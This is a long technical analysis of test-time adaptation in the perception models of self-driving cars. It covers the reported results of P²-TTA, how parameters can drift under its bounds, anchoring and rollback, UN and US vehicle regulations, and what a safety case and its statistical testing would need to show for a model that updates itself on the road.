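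| Condition | UniAD, path error | UniAD, collision rate | Mean recovery over six models, path error | Mean recovery over six models, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.38 → 1.25 m | 0.95 → 0.72% | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 1.03 → 1.00 m | 0.32 → 0.31% | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 1.18 → 1.13 m | 0.97 → 0.84% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 0.98 → 0.97 m | 0.33 → 0.32% | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Errors in position and heading, with motion blur | 1.68 → 1.25 m | 1.30 → 0.32% | 22.0% | 30.4% |

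The fog result is the least meaningful, although it looks the best. For five of the six models, artificial fog increased the path error only slightly, and adaptation reduced it by one to four centimetres. Their collision rates fell by 0.01 percentage points (one planned path in 10,000) or not at all, and nuScenes has only about 40,000 annotated frames. Only ST-P3, an older and much less accurate model, improved substantially in fog. Its path error fell from 5.77 to 3.78 metres and its collision rate from 5.38% to 3.15%.

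Snow is a better test because it did more damage. All six models improved, but most of the damage remained. UniAD's collision rate was still nearly three times as high as on clean images.

An adaptation step took 19.9 milliseconds on average across the models. UniAD's steps averaged 47.2 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 18.3. Some frames therefore took much longer than average, and a vehicle has to allow time for them.

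P²-TTA did no visible harm on clean images, where path error fell by 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4% on average over five models. In another test, image contrast worsened for 10 frames and recovered over the next 10, and the adapted models did better than the unadapted ones. These results support the claim that models stay competent after adapting, but they support it only for periods of seconds.

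### What the acceptance test adds

Fang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on UniAD under heavy noise.

| Version | Recovery, path error | Recovery, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Without the acceptance test | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| Without clipping | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Without the moving average | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Without any of the three | 13.6% | 21.2% |
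| All three, but only the position loss | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| All three, but only the entropy loss | 1.4% | 18.9% |

Without the acceptance test, the collision rate was 0.96%, slightly higher than the unadapted model's 0.95%. With no safeguards, it was 0.81%. Untested updates therefore led to more collisions when their size was limited than when it was not, which counts against the claim that small updates are safe because they are small. The differences are modest, and the paper gives averages over three runs without their spread, so the order could change in a larger test.

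A version of EATA without an acceptance test also reduced collisions. It learned from the same joint loss, but only on selected frames, and reversed 32.8% of the collision increase. P²-TTA's lead was clearer for path error, where the best competing method reversed 15.8% of the increase.

In the row with only the position loss, training on the car's past motion brought the planned paths closer to the recorded ones but increased collisions. The acceptance test relies on the same position error. It accepts an update if that error falls by any amount, whatever else changes, so it could accept an update that increases collisions.

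Suppose the car is driving along an empty, straight road at constant speed, so its next position is easy to predict. An update that improves this prediction by a centimetre but makes the model worse at detecting cyclists would pass, because no cyclist is in view. The worse detection would only matter at the next junction.

The test also needs an accurate position for the car. When random errors had standard deviations of up to about 1 metre in position and 2° in heading, UniAD recovered between 57.5% and 72.1% of its path error. It recovered 3.9% at 2 metres and 5°, and −0.3% at 4 metres and 10°. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres between tall buildings, so the acceptance test may be least reliable in city centres, where there are the most pedestrians.

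### Recorded roads and ten simulated routes

Most of the evidence for P²-TTA comes from recordings, which the planner can't influence, and from single 20-second scenes with a reset after each.

Small samples make some of the results hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues selected scenes with close interactions between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. In these scenes, adaptation reduced the average collision rate over four kinds of altered images from 0.80% to 0.40%. But the unadapted model had a collision rate of 1.15% on clean images and 0.19% on images with altered brightness. Altering the brightness is unlikely to have made driving six times safer, so chance probably plays a large part in these figures.

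On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the planned path for a few seconds while other road users do not react to it, seven planners recovered an average of 9.3% of their lost score. Each planner made only one update and then reset. The largest recovery, 30%, was a gain of 0.3 points out of 100.

Adapted models controlled a car continuously in only one set of tests, on ten routes in the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive. Under heavy noise, the number of routes with a collision fell with adaptation from seven to four for one model and by one for each of two others. It did not change for the remaining two models, which had collisions on seven and eight routes. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation, which favours the method.

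In the noise test on recordings, larger initial errors tended to shrink more, but the averages include some scenes that got worse after adaptation. The paper leaves when to pause adaptation to future work.

### How far small steps can lead

P²-TTA clips every parameter to within 0.005 of its moving average, but the average follows the parameters. If a parameter stays at the edge of its permitted range and every update passes the acceptance test, the average moves in each frame by

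(1 − 0.8) × 0.005 = 0.001

where 0.8 is the weight that the average gives to its previous value. The largest possible change from the original value after n frames is therefore

0.005 + (n − 1) × 0.001

| Frames without a reset | Time at 2 frames per second | Time at 10 frames per second | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.005 |
| 40 | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.044 |
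| 1,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1.0 |

This drift is derived from the published settings, and nobody has measured it. But Fang and colleagues do state that their bound moves with the average and does not limit the distance from the original weights.

Normalisation scales usually start training at 1, so a change of 1.0 could double a feature or switch it off. In the example with the score 2.0γ − 2.1, the decision flips when γ passes 1.05, which takes at least 47 frames. A nuScenes scene has about 40 annotated frames, so the published tests end just before this parameter could move far enough to cause the error.

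Typical drift should be much smaller than the worst case. If each step's direction were random, a parameter would be only about 0.03 from its original value after 1,000 frames. The acceptance test would also reject some updates. But the steps would not be random during an hour of fog, because the loss would tend to keep pushing the same parameters in the same direction.

### A fixed bound around the source weights

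Engineers could instead limit the distance from the source model itself:

|parameter − original value| ≤ R

With this rule, the largest possible change is the same after an hour as after a minute. If P²-TTA updates once per annotated frame, the resets in the published nuScenes tests already kept every parameter within about 0.044 of its original value, so a fixed bound of R = 0.044 would have given the same results.

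A fixed bound would prevent some useful corrections on longer drives and in severe conditions. In the earlier example of an edge feature in fog, the contrast dropped to 40%. A network with stored statistics could undo this by raising the feature's scale from 1 to 2.5 and its shift from 0 to 3.75. A fixed bound of 0.044 rules that out. P²-TTA's moving bound would allow it after 3,746 frames, or just over six minutes at ten frames per second, but it would also let the parameters move just as far in a harmful direction.

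One UniAD experiment may give a rough idea of how much benefit is lost with a fixed bound. When Fang and colleagues removed the moving average but kept the clipping, the recovery of path error fell from 29.5% to 12.8%. They don't explain what the clipping was centred on in that version. If it was centred on the original values, the updates had a fixed bound of 0.005, and more than half of the benefit was lost.

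A softer alternative is an anchor, a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards the source model:

penalty = λ × (distance from the source parameters)²

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that the pull stays equally strong when the source model has become useless. On the hardest of the long image streams, an unadapted ResNet-50 was right only 1.3% of the time, yet earlier methods kept pulling the adapted model towards it. The paper's method, RMEMSAFE, multiplies the penalty by

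reliability = 1 − entropy of the source model's prediction / largest possible entropy

On the hardest stream, this factor averaged about 0.27, which weakened the anchor by a factor of 3.8.

Loosening the anchor brought little benefit. ROID, an existing method that adapts only normalisation layers and has a fixed anchor, had an error of 86.1% on this stream. Without resets, RMEMSAFE had an error of 86.6% and did worse than ROID in seven of the nine tests. When both methods used the same kind of resets, RMEMSAFE did better in all nine, usually by about one percentage point or less. The methods differ in several other ways, so these differences in error can't be attributed to the anchor alone. Still, there is no sign here that a fixed anchor reduces accuracy much, even when it pulls towards a bad model.

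The reliability factor also depends on the source model being uncertain when it is wrong. The paper confirms that RMEMSAFE loses its advantage when the source model is confidently wrong. If the camera tips slightly, the source model may put a car in the wrong place without becoming less confident, so the anchor would stay strong.

With a hard limit, but not with a penalty, testers know before release that every model the vehicle could end up with lies inside the limit. They could test models near the edges and choose R accordingly. But even a tight limit doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. If 256 scales each move by 0.044 and all shift the score from the earlier example in the same direction, that score changes by more than 1.1.

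### Returning to earlier parameters

Storing the original values is cheap. UniAD's 30,208 adapted numbers take up about 120 kilobytes. Deciding when to restore them is much harder.

P²-TTA can roll back only one step. If an update fails the acceptance test, the method discards it before the planner uses it, which is the safest time to do so. But once an update passes, the method never tests it again. Each new test compares values with the latest accepted ones, not with those of the source model. Suppose 200 consecutive updates each reduce the position error slightly but also make the model a little worse at detecting cyclists. All of them would pass, and undoing the last one would leave the other 199 in place.

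*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a full rollback. A general planner handles ordinary driving, and adapters specialise it for difficult cases. When an adapted planner's uncertainty indicates a situation unlike those it was trained for, the system returns to the general planner. If the uncertainty is low in such a situation, the system keeps using the adapted planner.

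A rollback can also come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. The car needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A bad update makes the model miss the pedestrian, and the vehicle takes two seconds to detect the problem and restore the source model. By then, the car has travelled 28 metres and has 12 left. The restored model is the one the manufacturer tested, but even if the car brakes at once, it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

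Restoring the parameters also doesn't correct the information that many driving models carry forward from earlier frames, such as the tracks of other cars. If the adapted model has put a cyclist in the wrong lane, the restored model may keep using that position for several frames. A complete rollback would have to clear or recompute this information, and clearing it makes the model briefly worse at estimating speed.

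Finally, the source model may be less accurate than the adapted model that a reset replaces. In tests with a vision transformer on the hardest image stream, ROID had an error of 76.0% without resets and 76.5% with a reset every 1,000 updates. A method that automatically selected when to reset and which parameters to restore raised the error to 84.0%, close to the unadapted model's 86.6%. With ResNet-50, the same method lowered the error from 86.1% to 84.6%, so the effect of resets depends on the network.

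### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

Researchers mostly stop short of claiming that a small update is safe. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving system that estimates its own short-term risk and hands control to an expert when the estimate passes a threshold. The expert's actions then become training data. Even with an expert ready to take over, which a car that adapts by itself lacks, the paper describes its method as a way to reduce risk and not as "a guarantee of absolute safety".

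Fang and colleagues compare an adapted model with an unadapted one in the same bad conditions. They likewise do not claim that their test checks collision safety. Their comparison is suitable for deciding whether to adapt the model, but it doesn't show whether the car should be driving in those conditions at all. Under heavy noise, adaptation lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.95% to 0.72%, still about two and a half times its rate on clean images.

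The improvement could increase the total number of collisions if it leads an operator to keep driving in weather that would otherwise have stopped the service. An adapted car that makes 32% more decisions in such conditions has as many collisions as the unadapted one, since 0.95 is 1.32 times 0.72. Every additional kilometre adds risk compared with pulling over.

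## How vehicle rules and current practice treat software that changes

Vehicle rules are mostly written for software that a manufacturer finishes, tests and then installs in every car of the same type. Test-time adaptation (TTA) doesn't fit this pattern, because each car produces new versions of its model while it drives.

### One version for the fleet, or one for each vehicle

After a fleet update, all the cars run the same weights, so a fault that turns up in one car is present in all of them. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 km a day, the new version will have driven 200,000 km after one day. Engineers can load the same version on a test bench and replay the frames that led to a collision.

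Now suppose that the same 1,000 cars each make two TTA updates per second for eight hours a day. Together they produce 57.6 million model versions a day. Each version is in use for half a second, or about seven metres at 50 km/h, which is too little driving to judge it on its own. The fleet does accumulate experience with the adaptation method, but a good record in rain is weak evidence of how the method will perform in fog.

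Replaying a collision would require the weights the model was using at the time. Storing them is feasible for a lightweight update. The 30,208 numbers that Fang and colleagues adapt in UniAD would take up about 0.9 gigabytes per hour if saved twice per second.

This kind of vehicle-by-vehicle change is called "continuous learning at VIN level", after the vehicle identification number unique to each car. The term comes from a 2021 meeting of GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, which prepares rules for WP.29, the UN's world forum on vehicle regulations. The meeting report is in *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), from GlobalAutoRegs, an online collection of documents from these bodies.

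Russia's expert had argued that nobody can verify the performance of AI systems, and that regulators should treat AI as ordinary software with no design requirements of its own. An expert from CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, disagreed and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods, but he said regulation still had to address continuous learning at the level of individual vehicles (VIN level). GRVA ran out of time and put the subject on the agenda for its next session.

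### What counts as a new version

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them. In September 2022, GRVA discussed how R156 applies to AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the session report. On online learning, the expert from OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, supported GRVA's view that new versions of AI software relevant to a vehicle's type approval need approval under R156 before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union went further and wanted AI software "frozen and tested" before deployment.

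A perception model is relevant to the approval of a self-driving car, so how this view applies to TTA depends on whether every change of weights creates a new version. The session report doesn't address this. If every change does create a new version, the fleet in the example would need 57.6 million approvals a day, which would in effect prohibit TTA.

A manufacturer could argue instead that the approved software consists of the source model and the adaptation method, and that the current weights are only data the software stores. Cars already store values that differ between vehicles, such as camera extrinsics.

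The comparison is weak, however, because engineers can interpret the six extrinsic values and set limits for them, but can't do this for 30,208 network parameters. An authority that accepted the manufacturer's argument would have to assess every set of weights the method could reach, which is realistic only if the method keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the source model.

WP.29 addressed AI updates more directly in June 2024. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) recommends that software updates from AI functions "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification" and that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment.

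The recommendation is about functions, so the word "significantly" does not exempt an update just because it changes few parameters. Changing a single parameter can flip a detector's decision, as in the earlier example of the faint pattern. Useful adaptation is also supposed to change what the model detects, so a more helpful update is harder to call insignificant.

It is also unclear whether "significantly" applies to each update or to their total, which matters because small updates can add up.

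The 2024 document is not binding. It began as a draft resolution, and GRVA downgraded it to guidance in January 2024 because the work was still immature. Canada and the European Commission thought even an endorsement was unnecessary because the text would keep changing.

### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

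Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system, according to UN News (2026). They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests to check the manufacturer's claims.

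Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach could suit TTA better than a fixed test, because a manufacturer can present both results for one version and an argument about how the model changes.

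The same flexibility leaves manufacturers without a numerical target. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, objects that the draft GTR requires driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" without defining how to measure that level. It also finds no clear benchmark for when validation is sufficient. A manufacturer that wanted to use TTA would therefore not know in advance how much evidence an authority would accept, or how often an update would be allowed to make the model worse.

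Requirements for test environments could be a more immediate obstacle. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Most evidence for TTA comes from artificially altered images. Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in the usual artificial fog correlate weakly with scores in real fog, so a manufacturer would have trouble defending such fog as credible.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

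The in-service monitoring requirements in the new rules deal most directly with what happens after release. The draft GTR required manufacturers to report individual occurrences and to file periodic reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers two of the reporting triggers, medical attention and the towing of a vehicle, too broad.

Reports of this kind would be slow to reveal a problem with adaptation. If the 1,000 cars in the earlier example did 2% of their driving in fog, they would take 250 days to drive a million kilometres in it. If TTA doubled the rate of serious collisions in fog from one to two per million kilometres, the manufacturer would expect two collisions in that time instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

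Near misses are more frequent than crashes and could give an earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of near-miss indicators to the UN working group on automated driving, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

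But a self-driving car may measure these distances with the same perception model that TTA changes. If a tipped camera made the car ahead seem farther away than it was, the recorded gap would be too large, and the indicator would miss the danger. Monitoring an adapted model therefore needs some measurements that don't depend on it, such as those from a lidar the model doesn't use.

The new rules also require a data recorder. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the recorder as storing operational data around safety-related events. Those data and the version number may be enough to reconstruct what a fleet version of the software did. After TTA, investigators would also need the adapted weights, which AUTOCRYPT's description doesn't include.

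### What the rules leave open

No published summary of R185 or GTR 26 contains a rule specifically about models that learn in use. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists the main parts of the draft GTR: driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. It has no separate item for learning on the road. A short list can omit a clause, so this is weaker evidence than the wording of the regulations.

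AI did come up during the drafting. In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA filed a "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links to the GTR proposal. The title suggests that the industry wanted different or clearer wording on AI, but it doesn't show whether learning in use was the issue.

A guidance document will accompany both regulations. The summary of the May 2026 draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists subjects such as how to define an operational design domain (ODD), how to structure a safety case and which occurrences to report, but not software that learns in the vehicle. The guidance introduces no new obligations, so it could explain how existing requirements apply to TTA but not add a prohibition or a new test.

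If TTA made a model better in fog, a manufacturer might want to expand the ODD to include denser fog. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft doesn't make clear how manufacturers should handle changes to the ODD after certification. An ODD that expanded whenever the model adapted well would be even harder to certify, because the car would be relying on its own estimate of how well it had adapted.

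WP.29 now has a separate informal working group on AI, which held its sixth session in February 2026, according to the GlobalAutoRegs (2026) calendar. At the group's twelfth session, in October, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for manufacturers. It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation, and would complement the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The GlobalAutoRegs summary lists avoiding "re-approval of model updates" as one of the proposed system's advantages.

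That would be a marked change from 2022, when GRVA wanted approval before each new version went on the road. The proposal best suits fleet updates, where engineers can review every version under the manufacturer's change-control process. With TTA, nobody reviews a version before the car uses it. An audit could check how the company designed the adaptation method, but the summary doesn't specify whether "model updates" includes changes a vehicle makes by itself.

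Japan has raised a different concern, about end-to-end systems, in which a single network does the whole driving task. In its October 2026 paper, Japan points out that it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the main problems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. TTA would make behaviour even harder to reproduce, because the same frames can lead to a different path after an update.

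### When the rules take effect

The vote in June did not bring R185 into force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It won't apply in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date.

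GTR 26 has no common starting date for vehicles on the road. Each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a party that decides not to must explain why in writing. In January 2026, China's representative told GRVA that China was preparing a national regulation based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

| Document | Legal effect | Status |
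|---|---|---|
| R156 on software updates | Binding where countries apply it | In use; GRVA adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026 |
| Considerations on AI | None | Adopted in June 2024 |
| R185 | Binding where countries apply it | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Only through national law | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Guidance for R185 and GTR 26 | Adds no obligations | Possible adoption in March 2027 |
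| Dutch AI management system | None | Proposal of October 2026 |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives the date for the guidance. Some countries wanted to finish the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

WP.29's working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to R185 and GTR 26. The plan on GlobalAutoRegs has intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, so explicit rules on learning in use could be several years away. Manufacturers and authorities can bring questions about the existing text to an implementation workshop that GRVA set up in September 2026. Its recommendations may lead to amendments, but until then each approval authority will probably have to decide for itself how to treat a model that adapts.

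### Recalls in the United States

No US authority has to approve a perception model before a manufacturer releases it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the law requires those standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that much of GTR 26, including the safety case, regulates a company's internal processes and so fits poorly into this system. It still supported adopting the GTR.

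NHTSA therefore regulates mainly after release, through recalls for safety defects. Manufacturers can carry out some recalls remotely by changing software or operating limits.

In May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of their behaviour on flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the vehicles would slow down for the water but might not stop. The slowing suggests that they had detected something. They may have misjudged the water's depth, which is hard to tell from the surface, or the planner may have responded wrongly to a correct detection. A more confident perception model would not necessarily have helped in either case.

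As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the vehicles' operational design domain (ODD) by restricting where and when they drive. The restriction works for all the vehicles at once, whatever caused the defect, and leaves software improvements for later.

In July 2026, Zoox, another robotaxi company, announced a recall involving smoke. In smoke, as in fog, test-time adaptation could at best help with objects that remain partly visible.

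A recall covers a defined group of vehicles, which is easy to identify when they all run the same software. With TTA, a dangerous fault might exist only in cars that had recently spent an hour in fog. The group would change from day to day, and a car that had reset its model overnight would no longer show the fault. NHTSA could avoid this problem by treating the adaptation method as the defect and recalling every car that uses it. But investigators would first need a record of the weights to show that the method had caused the failure.

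NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists continuous safety monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement" among the possible topics. The guidance could eventually address learning in individual vehicles.

### What manufacturers say they do

No manufacturer is publicly known to update the weights of a perception model inside individual vehicles on the road. One could be doing so without disclosing it, since companies have commercial reasons not to describe their software in detail. But it would have to explain the practice to the authorities in any country that requires approval of new versions. OICA, the manufacturers' association, supported that requirement in 2022.

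Camera self-calibration is a common practice that is easy to confuse with TTA. It changes the car's stored extrinsics but not its network, so it is not an example of a model learning on the road.

Manufacturers may also describe their cars as learning from the fleet. If they mean that engineers train the next version on uploaded frames, the result is a fleet update.

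## What a safety case for an updating model would have to show

Under the UN rules of June 2026, authorities will judge a self-driving system largely by its manufacturer's safety case. If the perception model adapts on the road, the safety case has to cover versions that don't exist yet when the authority reads it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides a claim about safety into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a road-sign detector, where one aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver.

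To support a claim that the detector meets its performance requirement in fog, the manufacturer needs test results and evidence that the test images represent the fog the car will encounter, that the test computer behaves like the one in the car, and that the testing was independent of the development. In an illustrative plot, the detector's mAP falls as the fog thickens, and it no longer meets the requirement once the fog passes 0.5 on the test's scale. The safety case has to state that the claim holds only up to that level.

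The safety case depends on every part of its argument. For example, if the fog in the test images is unrealistic, the claim about real roads can be false even when the test results are accurate.

### What the standards require after a change

The American standard UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), explains how to build and evaluate a safety argument, including processes over the vehicle's lifetime. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard doesn't require any particular technology or design. A manufacturer can therefore use test-time adaptation (TTA) if it supplies a convincing safety argument for it.

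Two international standards divide the hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip. ISO 21448, last revised in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. An adapter that has learned to miss cyclists belongs under ISO 21448, because the software is working as designed.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It calls for "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" during operation. For changes to a model, it lists retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, in that order. A fleet update can follow this sequence, but TTA puts new weights into use before anyone could re-validate them.

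AMLAS, from the University of York, is the most detailed method for the machine-learning part of a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, from defining the model's role in the system to deploying it, and manufacturers have to repeat the deployment stage for every update. In the road-sign example, the car's software library rounds the weights to a lower precision than the development computer used, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware. TTA can change the weights by more than this rounding does, and it changes them repeatedly while the car is driving.

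AMLAS mainly covers models that learn offline from labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn from rewards, and Paterson and colleagues plan an extension for assurance throughout a system's life.

Retraining a model may invalidate its safety case, because even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects. According to Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, current practice is therefore to assess the new model from scratch. They propose reassessing only what has changed and suggest that frozen parts of a network may not need new assurance work.

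This idea is attractive for adapters, but it works better for some kinds of evidence than others. Records of how engineers collected and checked the original training data remain valid, but test scores don't, because an active adapter changes the inputs to the frozen layers after it. Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining, and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally.

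### How much testing one version needs

Suppose a model misses a pedestrian with probability p, and each encounter with a pedestrian is an independent trial. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To support the claim that the model misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If there is one miss, they need about 47,000.

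One camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but consecutive frames are far from independent. With the correlation of 0.95 from the red-bus example, 39 frames count as one independent observation, so the test would take 32.5 hours. Even that estimate is too low, because all the frames may come from the same fog and the same few streets.

Counting each new pedestrian as one trial is more realistic. If a car encounters one every ten minutes in fog, 30,000 encounters take 5,000 hours of driving in fog. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive eight hours a day, 2% of it in fog, would accumulate those hours in about a month.

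With test-time adaptation, every encounter would test a different version of the model. One success in one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is almost no information.

The 30,000 encounters provide evidence about the process that produced the versions. If that process stays the same and future drives resemble the tested ones, the bound applies to the average failure rate over all versions. If engineers change the learning rate, they have to start counting encounters again from zero. The average can also hide bad drives. If the model misses a tenth of pedestrians on one drive in 1,000 and none on the others, its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

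### Approving every version

The most cautious approach is to let no version drive until it has passed the full set of tests. The safety case then needs only the usual premises, that the tests represent conditions on the road and that the car is running the version that was tested. This approach also fits best with AMLAS and the UN working party's 2022 position.

Full testing takes far longer than the half-second between two updates, and the fog may have gone by the time an updated model passes. A car could run a shorter test on board, but 1,000 independent images without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Such a test could detect a collapsed model but not a slight drop in cyclist detection.

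Instead of adapting each car separately, a manufacturer could collect fog recordings from the fleet, train one adapter, test it and send it to every car. Such a fleet update would give up speed, the main attraction of test-time adaptation, but the delay may not matter much for a condition that returns every winter.

### Approving a set of versions in advance

A manufacturer could instead define all the model versions a car may use and show before release that each one is acceptable. The car could then switch between them without further approval. This argument holds only if the car can't leave the approved set and the evidence covers every version in it.

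Even with a limit on how far each weight may move, there are far too many possible combinations of weights to test individually. Random sampling isn't enough, because an optimiser can find combinations of small changes that sampling would almost never produce. Testers would have to search deliberately for the worst weights within the limit. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds, could in principle cover every allowed combination. But Paterson and colleagues point out that it doesn't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, even when the weights are fixed.

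This objection loses much of its force if the set is small. Suppose engineers train eight fog adapters before release and the car chooses among them. The same recorded encounters can test all eight. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, each adapter gets an eighth of the permitted 5% chance of error:

n = ln(8/0.05)/0.0001 ≈ 51,000 encounters without a miss

So testing eight versions takes less than twice as many encounters as testing one. Even a million versions would take only 168,000, because the number of encounters grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. The amount of computation grows much faster, because testers have to run every encounter through every version. Drift-TTA, which adjusts 36 gates in a vision transformer, would have about 10^25 possible versions if each gate had only five settings. For that many versions, the formula gives just over 600,000 encounters, each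 of which would have to be run through all 10^25 versions.

Medical regulation offers a precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A December 2022 law made an exception for changes that FDA has approved in advance in a predetermined change control plan.

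FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. An edition issued in December 2024 expressly includes changes that software makes automatically, and it recommends that the manufacturer set acceptance criteria beforehand. FDA's approval therefore also covers part of the update process.

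Two features of FDA's approach to AI medical devices would be useful for vehicles. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), manufacturers should assess the risks of changes individually and cumulatively, which matters when many small updates add up. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a change plan, FDA requires a comparison with the version from before any planned changes. A similar rule for cars would keep the source model as the reference, so that a series of slight losses could not gradually lower the standard.

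The precedent is weaker for a model that learns continuously. Healthcare Dive reports that planned changes should be specific and that manufacturers should be able to verify them. A new fog adapter fits that description better than an update whose content depends on the next frame. Healthcare Dive also reported that an FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices don't use such change plans, even for ordinary updates.

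### Approving the update process

If a car updates its own perception model on the road, the manufacturer has to argue that the updates are seldom harmful, that a monitor detects harmful ones in time, and that the car can then reach a safe state.

The natural trial is a complete drive that starts with the source model and includes every update. To show that fewer than 1 drive in 10,000 ends with a harmful model, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent drives in fog, none of which ends with one. If each drive lasted an hour, the fleet of 1,000 cars would take about six months to complete them. The adapted model could run in the background while the approved model drives, and engineers could label the cases in which the two disagree. But this wouldn't show how other road users respond to the adapted model's driving, and it would miss errors that both models make.

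A safety case can multiply the failure rates of adaptation and its monitor only if the failures are independent. If adaptation goes wrong on 1 drive in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 harmful update in 100, the combined rate would then be 1 in 100,000. But a tipped camera can both cause the harmful update and leave the model's confidence unchanged. If the monitor misses half of the harmful updates for this reason, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000.

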